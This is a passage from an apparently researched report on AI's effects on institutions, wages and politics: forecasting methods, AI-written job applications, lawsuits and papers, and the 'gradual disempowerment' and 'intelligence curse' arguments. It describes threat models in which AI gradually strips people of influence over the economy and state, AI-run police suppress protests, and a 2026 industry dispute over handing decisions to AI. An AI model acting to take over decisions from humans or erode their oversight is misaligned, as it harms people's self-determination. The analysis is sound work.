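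Expert panels provide numerical estimates. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 such studies on AI in areas such as health care and manufacturing. It also warns that question wording, the choice of experts, and anchoring, in which people stay too close to a number they have already seen, can make surveys misleading. Asking the same people repeatedly helps separate real changes of mind from noise.

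*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks 339 experts from industry, academia and policy to forecast the effects of AI. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030 and to provide daily companionship for 15% of adults. The Institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on earlier questions.

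Later surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute asked more about society. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the risk that large economies will become less democratic. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts suggesting that rapid progress could raise life expectancy by ten years and make people wealthier, but not necessarily happier. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* repeats a question from 2025 about AI's overall effect on society by 2040, so readers can see how opinion has changed.

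Another survey, Elon University's *Being Human in 2035* (2025), asked about 300 experts how AI would affect twelve human capacities and traits. More of them expected harm than benefit for nine, including empathy, deep thinking and sense of purpose. They were more hopeful about curiosity, decision-making and creativity. But people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply, and it is unclear how anyone could tell in 2035 whether the experts were right about empathy.

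Precise questions can go wrong too. In one early question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each description of the pace of AI progress, then reported their answers as probabilities. A panellist who was certain that 25% would choose "rapid progress" would answer 25%, even if she saw no chance of it becoming the majority view. The Institute revised its report after critics explained the mistake, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

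Most of the panel's figures also describe first-order effects or broad totals. If 15% of adults talk to an AI companion every day, some may put off looking for a partner, while others may gain the confidence to find one. The panel could also ask about marriage rates, but most of its members know more about AI than about marriage.

### Policies that work tolerably in many futures

Governments often have to act before anyone can say which forecast is right. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described a method for this, now known as robust decision making. Analysts use a computer model to test several policies in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions in which a promising policy fails, change the policy to cope with them, and test it again.

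A small version needs only a table. For example, a government preparing its small-claims courts for nearly free legal advice could change nothing, automate all small claims now, or build an automated tribunal but open it only if the wait for a hearing exceeds six months. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| Policy | Slow diffusion | Compressed progress | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
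| Change nothing | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Automate now | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Automate if the queue exceeds six months | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The policy of waiting for a queue is close to the best in every column, though it is never the best. Analysts measure this by regret, the gap between a policy's score and the best score available in the same future. The largest regret is 8 points for changing nothing, 6 for automating now and 3 for waiting for a queue.

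People who disagree about AI could still agree on this policy. If compressed progress and full replacement are equally likely, waiting for a queue has the highest average score as long as the probability of slow diffusion is between about 29% and 83%. The government needs a more exact figure only if it has reason to think the probability is outside that range.

But the choice of scores can decide the result. Someone who believes that every citizen has a right to a human judge would give automation a low score in every column. The method also cannot protect against a future that nobody included. And a policy that responds to events works only if some institution can still respond. Under compressed progress, the queue might pass six months before officials published the previous quarter's figures.

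### Which method suits which question

The futures wheel is the best place to start when people don't yet know what to ask, especially if they come from different occupations. Once they have a short list of events that affect one another, cross-impact analysis can show whether the probabilities they assign to those events are consistent. Hanson's approach is most useful for questions about prices and wages under one clearly defined technology, because those answers depend less on human psychology than answers about marriage or religion do.

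Historical analogy works better for questions about how institutions respond and how long they take, if the people in those institutions keep the roles they had in the earlier case. Role-playing suits conflicts between a few parties, such as a government and the companies it wants to regulate. An expert panel is most useful for quantities that somebody will later measure, such as hours worked or life expectancy. Robust decision making is for people who have to choose a policy while the other methods still give conflicting answers.

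## What happens to schools, courts and hiring when effort becomes cheap?

The futures wheel began with a hypothetical event, nearly free legal advice, but American courts are already seeing many more lawsuits from people without lawyers. Other institutions have a similar problem. Employers ask for cover letters, universities ask for essays and journals ask for finished papers. Writing these takes time, which limits how many people apply or submit and can also show something about them.

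Economists call an act a costly signal if it conveys information because it is harder for some people than for others. Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973, with education as his main example. Suppose a job is worth 100 units of effort to anyone who gets it, and a good application takes able people 60 units but everyone else 120. Able people apply because they gain 40, and the others stay away because they would lose 20, so the employer can take the application itself as proof of ability.

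AI then cuts these costs to 5 and 10, and everyone applies. If a fifth of the population is able, the able share of applicants falls from 100% to 20%, so an application no longer helps distinguish able people from the rest.

Competition for jobs does not solve this. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs and the employer, unable to tell them apart, draws lots. A one-in-five chance at a job worth 100 is worth 20, which still outweighs the effort of applying for everyone. The employer gets about 4 able workers instead of 20, but the applicants as a group are better off. Previously the 20 able people gained 40 each, or 800 in total. Now they gain 15 each and the other 80 people gain 10 each, for a total of 1,100. The effort that applying used to take helped the employer identify able workers, but it also used up a lot of people's time.

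The signal fails in this example because AI makes the task almost as easy for less able people as for able ones. If AI had made it easier only for able people, the signal would still work. In Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can blur differences in skill under some conditions and reveal them more sharply under others. Effort may also have been a poor signal all along. Tenants with strong and weak cases may find a legal complaint equally hard to write, in which case the difficulty keeps both out of court.

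### Application letters

Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) studies coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal and name their price. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers there receive about 60 applications within a few minutes, so any clue to quality is valuable. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the worker had spent on it.

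Before language models became common, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on a platform where prices ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models became common, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the job would be finished. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

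Galdin and Silbert estimated how this loss could affect hiring by building a model of the earlier market and removing the written signal from it. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they were at a disadvantage once employers could compare little besides price. Wages fell by 5%. Employers were slightly better off because the lower wages more than made up for hiring weaker workers.

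The fall in the value of tailoring was observed, but the 19% and 14% figures come from a model in which letters give employers no information. Employers elsewhere can also hold interviews or set trial tasks, so the effect on ordinary hiring may be smaller.

AI can still help an individual applicant. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that access to the Freelancer.com tool raised workers' chances of a callback and improved the weakest writers' letters most. This is compatible with Galdin and Silbert's result, because a better letter stands out only while most other letters are worse. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters but did not get them more interviews, since it mostly improved standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good human-written letters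 more.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

Suing in an American federal court costs $405 and requires a complaint that meets strict rules. From 2005 to 2022, people without lawyers brought or defended about 11% of civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that this share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 for 2026 by May.

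The growth came mostly in areas where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened, such as civil rights and foreclosure. Cases that require years of expert work, such as patent disputes, hardly contributed. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 200 complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026.

Everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes other causes: household debt was rising, people who fall behind get sued, and in 2025 federal agencies stopped bringing many of the cases that protect consumers and civil rights. The paper also notes that AI detectors can wrongly flag people writing in a second language.

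Debt does not easily explain the growth, because almost all of it was among people who sued. Cases brought by plaintiffs without lawyers nearly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while defendants without lawyers became slightly less common. The retreat of federal agencies may explain part of the jump in 2025, but the share had already reached 14.5% in 2024. AI is probably a major cause, though nobody can say how much of the increase it explains.

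Case outcomes barely changed. Among cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 63%, compared with 60% before, and 23% settled, compared with 20%. Outright wins stayed below 1%. Because there were more cases, the number of settlements more than doubled, from about 390 a quarter to over 900. Outcomes should have become much worse if the work of drafting a complaint had kept out mainly weak claims, so these results suggest that it had also kept out people with reasonable ones.

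Legal complaints that look AI-written are dismissed more often. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) searched 12,842 complaints for features typical of AI prose, such as sentences of even length. Among complaints not written on a court form, the flagged ones contained 37% more legal citations per thousand words than the others, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. One explanation is that chatbots easily produce citations but cannot supply the facts a claim needs. Another is that they encourage people with weak cases to sue.

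The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Cohen-Sasson estimates that about 14% of the freely written complaints show visible AI drafting. If judges dismiss those complaints 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point. His method also misses people who used AI lightly, for research or translation, and who may have done better.

Plaintiffs who had not appeared in the data before filed 79.4% of flagged complaints, against 70.2% of the others, so AI seems to be bringing in new people. One litigant, Zhong, said in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that AI was "a game changer" for people like him, who speak English as a second language and have no legal training. The poorest have gained less, as the share of self-represented plaintiffs who obtained a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, although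 the number who did rose by roughly 30%.

Each case also generates more docket entries. By spring 2025, self-represented cases averaged 23.3 entries in their first 180 days, up from 16.9, and cases with lawyers on both sides averaged 22.5, up from 18.2. Courts were still finishing cases at the usual pace. But only Congress can create more federal judgeships, and the judiciary's interim guidance bars judges from drafting opinions with AI, so the courts have few ways to keep up if filings continue to grow.

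### Papers and public comments

*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,957 submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal. Submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release, and papers with AI-assisted abstracts accounted for nearly all of the increase. Before review, editors rejected 44% of papers with little or no AI writing and 70% of those whose abstracts were mostly AI-written. They invited revisions of 11.9% of the first group and 3.2% of the second.

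This does not show that AI makes a given paper worse, because authors with weaker papers may use AI more. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI use and rejection was no longer statistically significant. Teams based in countries where English is not the main language had a higher rejection rate, and using AI did not reduce their disadvantage at the first screening, although they might have been expected to gain most from it.

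Polished writing is no longer a useful clue to the quality of the work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, across three online archives, more complex prose was associated with a better chance of journal publication for papers written without AI, but a worse chance for AI-assisted papers. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) is more favourable, finding among 69,209 health informatics articles that AI-assisted writing was not simply a mark of poor scholarship. But those articles had already been published, whereas the *Organization Science* figures include papers that editors rejected.

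People qualified to judge the work are scarce. One editor quoted in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) invites about five reviewers to get two reviews. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026), submissions in early 2026 rose most at the smallest journals, where they were up 81%, compared with 20% at the largest.

Government consultations were vulnerable to machine-written comments even before ChatGPT. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019), Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, described having a program write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid scheme. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments the government received. He then told officials and withdrew them. People who tried to tell his comments from real ones did no better than chance. An agency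 can no longer learn much from the number of comments on each side, but it can still learn from a comment that points out a fact it had missed.

### Schoolwork

An employer who finds a better way to identify good workers can drop application letters and lose nothing. A school cannot drop the essay so easily, because pupils learn by writing it. A pupil who hands in an AI-written essay misses that practice, and the teacher can't use the essay to judge what the pupil has learned.

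In September 2026 the two largest American school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles has a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* Such rules can protect the practice students get in class, but they do much less for homework, which students do out of teachers' sight.

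The research gives little support to either banning AI in schools completely or adopting it enthusiastically. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, so a complete ban would also stop the better use. However, neither use helped consistently.

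Oral examinations are another possibility, since a student who did not write an essay will struggle to defend it. But examining 150 students for twenty minutes each takes 50 hours, while supervising a written examination takes only a few. Oral examinations also favour confident speakers over students who stammer or are still learning the language, some of whom did well when they were assessed by essay.

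### What institutions can ask for instead

The simplest replacement for effort is money. In the example at the start, a fee of 92 would bring the total cost of applying to 97 for able people and 102 for the others, so only the able would apply again. But they would gain 3 instead of 40. Any fee below 90 or above 95 would fail to separate the two groups. In practice, the fee would separate people by how easily they could pay. *California Management Review* introduced a submission fee in September 2026 after finding that its limits on submissions were not enough.

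Most journals and archives that have acted have chosen limits instead. Since October 2026 arXiv, the archive where many scientists post their papers, has accepted only two submissions a month from each person. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, explains why a limit can do more than reduce the pile. Someone who may submit only two papers has to choose the best two. If an author has *M* papers whose quality is spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, and may submit *K* of them, their average quality is expected to be

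1 − (*K* + 1) / (2(*M* + 1)).

If an author has ten papers and submits only the best two, the average quality of the submissions is 0.86, compared with 0.5 if the author submits all ten. If AI doubles the author's output to twenty papers, the average under the same limit rises to 0.93. With a limit in place, easier production therefore improves what editors receive, provided that authors can rank their own work. Lawford cites evidence that they can. Authors greatly overestimate their chances of acceptance, but at one large machine-learning conference their rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did.

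A fee deters some authors more than others. If it deterred everyone equally, it would work better than a limit, because an author with five excellent papers could submit all five. Suppose half the authors find any given fee twice as burdensome as the other half do, perhaps because their universities won't pay it. In Lawford's model, once each author has eight papers, a fee high enough to cut submissions to an average of two per author shuts out the poorer half entirely. This result assumes that no paper is worth more than a fixed maximum. If the differences between authors were less abrupt, the poorer ones would drop out gradually.

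Courts cannot use the same limit, since people have a right to sue. Any limit per person also requires checking that each account belongs to a different person, or an author could open a second one. Weyl, Evans and White (2026), in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, favour digital credentials that let people prove they are unique human beings without revealing their names. They also suggest admitting someone to a system when two friends who are already members vouch for them. But they warn that checks can exclude the wrong people. Failures of India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, have denied food rations and pensions to some of the people who needed them most.

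Vouching already happens in hiring, where an employer who can't trust letters may ask staff whom they would recommend. A recommendation is hard to fake because the person giving it risks embarrassment, but it doesn't help a capable applicant whom nobody on staff knows. Galdin and Silbert found that what employers could see on a worker's profile on the platform they studied, such as past ratings, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Employers there who relied on reputation would have missed most of the talent.

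The easiest response is to let AI do the reading. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites an analysis of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs, in which fully AI-written reviews gave scores too similar to separate strong papers from weak ones. Current models may well judge better. But applicants can use the same models to rewrite an application until it scores well, so a screening system needs information that applicants can't easily change, such as work done under supervision.

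### Will AI destroy institutions or open them up?

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press. They define an institution as the shared norms and values in a field, which organisations put into practice. It lasts because people inside and outside it believe in its purpose and competence, and its members can adapt it as circumstances change.

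They argue that AI weakens institutions in three ways, even when it works as designed. People hand over tasks that require skill, and their expertise fades. Automated decisions remove moments when someone might have stopped to think or object. People who consult a machine deal less with colleagues, so they lose the relationships through which they would have argued, learned and come to share a purpose.

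Peer review offers some support for Hartzog and Silbey's prediction. Gartenberg and colleagues found that heavily AI-written reviews were harder to read and narrower, with more attention to theory and less to data. In the courts, though, the pressure has come from litigants using AI, and judges still decide the cases. Journals have also changed their rules within months, showing the adaptability that Hartzog and Silbey say institutions need to survive. Their prediction is most plausible for an institution so overloaded by other people's use of AI that it hands its own judgement to AI as well. That could happen under slow diffusion, and compressed progress would leave less time to find a better response.

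Others expect AI to help people whom institutions have always kept out. They start from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining took no time or money and everyone's rights were clear, people would settle many conflicts by agreement. Suppose a bar will earn $500 from a late concert, and each of 400 neighbours would pay up to $3 for a quiet night. If each paid the bar $2 to cancel, the bar would receive $800 and everyone would gain. But arranging this would take more than $3 worth of each neighbour's time, so nobody tries, and the city makes one rule for all concerts.

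In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, suggests that AI agents could negotiate many such agreements on people's behalf. *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), a working paper by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, likewise predicts that agents will make it easier to search, communicate and write contracts. But it also predicts congestion, as agents send more requests than recipients can handle.

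Easy negotiation would not remove every obstacle. Each neighbour would do best to have her agent say she doesn't mind the noise, and let the others pay for quiet. A neighbour who couldn't spare $2 would have no say, unless the law gave her a right to quiet that the bar had to buy.

The hope is most reasonable where both sides can refuse a deal. If the bar doesn't like the neighbours' offer, it can hold the concert, and the agents will have taken up little of anyone's time. But a judge can't ignore a lawsuit, so each easily written complaint takes up time that other litigants are waiting for. The rise in settlements suggests that AI is already helping some people bargain, but they can do so partly because the other side would otherwise have to answer them in court.

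Better bargaining also has limits if people lose their leverage. If AI fully replaced workers, employers would no longer need them, and even a perfect negotiator could get a worker only what the law or someone's goodwill still provided.

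## Would governments and firms still serve people they do not need?

People whose employers no longer needed them would have to rely more on the law. But their influence over the law may also depend on governments needing them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could gradually remove this need, until people had permanently lost their influence over the economy, culture and the state. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

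### From dependence to disempowerment

The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people today because they need them. A café sells coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody pays them to work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

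People also control institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people may matter more, though it is hard to notice because nobody has lived without it.

AI could take over work because each person who decides to use it has a good reason. A firm whose staff check every decision loses customers to a faster rival, and a government that keeps human pilots worries about a neighbour that doesn't. The change can begin before AI is good enough to do the work. If students expect AI to replace radiologists, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals will need AI more.

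As governments and firms need people less, people's deliberate means of controlling them weaken. Consumers with a smaller share of total income have less effect on what firms produce, and a strike does little harm to a firm that can replace the strikers. Elections may continue, but ministers may ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, until neither voters nor politicians can follow the reasons for a decision. Police could also use sufficiently capable AI to stop protests before they begin.

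Losses in one area can also cause losses in others. Suppose a government responds to mass unemployment by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People can afford food again, but they depend on the government, and the government depends on a few companies that can threaten to leave. Those companies can spend some of their growing income on lobbying. AI may also change which ideas spread, and therefore what voters want.

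The same connections can work in people's favour, since a government that still answers to voters can break up a company. Kulveit and colleagues reply that nothing guarantees this. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to influence legislators and public opinion. Much would depend on how much control people still had when they noticed the first losses.

The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than they do now but have less and less say in where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food or housing, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

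Some of these steps could happen under slow diffusion. Firms can replace some staff, and students can abandon some careers, while most work still needs people. Automating the police and army would also take much less than replacing all workers, though the government would still need taxpayers. But people would lose nearly all their economic leverage only if AI and robots could do all the essential work. Until then, people who can do what machines can't may become more valuable. In a simplified projection in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete, so rising wages would be poor evidence that people's position was secure.

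### How wages can last while labour's share vanishes

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what full replacement could do to wages. It assumes that AGI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as may be true of producing energy or moving goods. In his model, AI eventually does all bottleneck work, possibly alongside people. Other work, such as hospitality or crafts, may remain with people because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

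In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, let *Q* be the economy's computing power, *H* the computing power needed to replace all its workers, and *A* the output from one unit. Then

output = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

labour's share = *H* / (*Q* + *H*).

For example, suppose it would take 10 units of computing power to replace each of 100 workers, and each unit produces $5,000 of output a year. *H* is then 1,000, and each worker earns $50,000. An employer won't pay more than that, because 10 units of computing power would do the same work. If workers earned less, employers would compete to hire them and use the computing power elsewhere.

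| Computing power (*Q*) | Output | Wage per worker | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% |
| 99,000 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% |

The wage stays the same while output grows, so its share of output falls towards zero. The last column also shows how much output the economy would lose if every worker went on strike, which falls from half in the first row to 1% in the last. Workers could therefore keep their standard of living and still lose their leverage.

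Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. A small group of workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive market their wages in the AGI economy would be at least as high as the value of that output. But the zone would need land and energy, and if these were scarce, it would have to compete with data centres for them. Total wages could then fall below their old level, although AGI might also increase the supply of energy and usable land.

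Restrepo's result is more hopeful than Hanson's forecast of wages near subsistence, although in both, wages depend on the cost of the hardware that could replace a worker. Restrepo assumes that this cost eventually stops falling. His result is also about workers as a group, so some workers could still suffer a sudden pay cut when AI learns their last scarce skill.

On Restrepo's figures, computing power will not far exceed human labour for some time. He cites estimates of about 10^21 operations a second for the world's computers and 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. Eight billion brains would then have 80,000 to 8 million times the computing power of the world's computers. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate Forethought's paper used for AI hardware, computers would catch up in about 12 to 17 years. AI could match human labour sooner if it needed less computing power than a brain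 to do the same work.

### Is AI income like oil income?

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the political side of this problem the "intelligence curse". The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to have poor and badly governed populations. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of their argument, says that labour-replacing AI will reduce society's incentives to care about people and entrench whoever already has power.

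A government funded by taxes on wages gains when its citizens are healthy and well educated, while one funded by oil can manage with wells, ports and soldiers to guard them. Drago and Laine expect governments funded by taxes on AI companies to have a similar incentive to neglect their people. They think the effect would be stronger than with oil, because oil eventually runs out and some people are still needed to extract and defend it.

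But AI could provide services directly. An oil-rich government that wants a clinic has to pay doctors, while one with capable AI might offer much of the same care for almost nothing. Even a ruler with little interest in public health might then allow it.

Research on oil only partly supports the comparison. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo doubted that oil was the cause, since countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed individual countries over long periods, starting before oil production in some cases. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources,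 and in many tests the countries became more democratic. Venezuela, for example, was already a major oil exporter when it became a democracy in 1958.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil made transitions to democracy less likely only after those takeovers. If they are right, the danger depends on who receives the money, and a government that collected little of the income from AI would face a different problem, with companies holding the power.

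Norway had been a stable democracy for over sixty years when it found large oil reserves in 1969. It now has a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, 2019) found that most of the countries it studied became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. That is encouraging for established democracies, although Norway still needed its citizens as workers and soldiers.

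Autocracies with similar oil income also treat their people differently. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil wealth when they fear a revolt, and Oman's sultan had faced an armed rebellion. If so, automating the army and police could matter more than the loss of tax revenue, because rulers would have less reason to fear a revolt. Oil states offer no precedent for this, since all of them have so far relied on soldiers who could mutiny.

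Pensioners are a better example of people who hold political power without working. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), Andrea Campbell argued that Social Security, the American state pension, helped turn older people into one of the country's most politically active groups by giving them income, free time and a benefit to defend. In 2005, President George W. Bush proposed moving part of it into private accounts, but Congress never voted on the plan.

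Pensioners also have advantages that a whole population without work would lack. They paid taxes for decades, so others feel they have earned their pensions, and today's workers defend the system partly because they expect to retire. The government still needs those workers, as every democracy so far has needed the work of at least some of its voters.

### What could protect people who are not needed

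AI systems might take over the protective role of human officials and soldiers as well as their tasks. Developers could train a military AI to refuse an order to attack peaceful protesters, and it might do so more reliably than frightened conscripts. But whoever controls the training would decide which orders it refuses. AI that serves citizens individually would not be enough to protect them either. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its instructions. For example, an AI adviser that serves a shopkeeper's interests might correctly advise her to replace her staff because her competitors are replacing theirs.

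Property could protect people more directly. If the 100 workers in the earlier example owned a tenth of the computing power through a pension fund, they would receive about 11% of output in the last row instead of 1%. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the returns. Ownership still depends on a government willing to enforce it. British monarchs kept their palaces after losing nearly all their power, but the Romanovs in Russia lost their property and were later killed.

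Rules made early can also outlast the balance of power that produced them. In 1787 small American states secured equal representation in the Senate, and under the Constitution no state can lose it without its consent. Wyoming still has as many senators as California, which has more than sixty times as many people. A constitutional right to a share of AI income might last in the same way, if people won it while they still had leverage and courts kept enforcing it.

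Supporting people would also become cheaper relative to output. In the example, giving each worker an extra $50,000 would take half of output in the first row but only 1% in the last. A government could then look after its citizens at little cost, unless land or energy became the limit. The danger is that it might no longer need to look after them.

Competition between governments could push even that 1% down, and researchers disagreed about this at a workshop on society after AGI in July 2025. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* summarises the talks. Morgan MacInnes, presenting work with Allan Dafoe, argued that technological competition sometimes pressures states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell responded with a game-theory model in which states can preserve welfare under some conditions, such as when only two compete.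 Joe Carlsmith asked whether cooperative groups can survive against rivals that devote everything to growth. Richard Ngo looked for a model of good relations between very unequal beings, such as parents and children.

David Duvenaud, who co-organised the workshop and co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thought the historical parallels had been useful and that the main forces shaping the future were not a complete mystery. But he wished the speakers had made more precise predictions, and said that "no one has yet proposed, in my mind, any especially plausible trajectory" in which AGI arrives and human interests still count. He also worried that the event would make it seem as if experts were calmly handling the problem. The organisers planned a second workshop for December 2025 on culture, economics and governance.

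### The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

By late 2026 the leaders of AI companies were arguing publicly about whether people should give up control voluntarily. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, criticised a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will increasingly run governments and companies. He said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus*.

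Some people think it would be good to let AI make decisions for humanity. They argue that if AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide will cause avoidable deaths. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a "handover" in which humanity entrusts its future to a benevolent AI. She objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

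Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that a common view inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

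Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called letting AI govern "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*), and distinguished it from letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He had mixed views on the tasks, and thought companies might need to slow some uses of AI to protect jobs or to keep AI from building its successors too autonomously. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

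The two sides' stated positions are close. Castro notes that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month. Critics doubt that the statements mean much. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements reasonably suggest support for handover. Lovely (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* to the whole industry's attempt to replace human work, which nobody voted for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most of the companies know that handover is unpopular and a poor solution but have no better one. The only alternative he considers less bad is not building superintelligent AI.

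Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is clear for a self-driving car, but less so inside a government. A minister might have AI choose which problem a bill should address, write the bill and forecast its effects. She would have handed over only tasks and would still make the decision by signing the bill, but she might have no independent way to judge it. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who writes as roon, as saying that "it is easy to be against handoff in principle", but that organisations keep giving more of themselves over to AI because doing so has made them successful. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes this process, which could continue even if every executive in the dispute sincerely opposed it.

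## How does culture change when machines write, recommend and converse?

People who insist on making the final decision could still find that AI had influenced what they wanted. People have always picked up many of their beliefs from what they read, what is recommended to them and whom they talk to, and AI systems already write, recommend and converse. Kulveit and colleagues say people might gradually lose influence over culture, as well as over the economy and the state.

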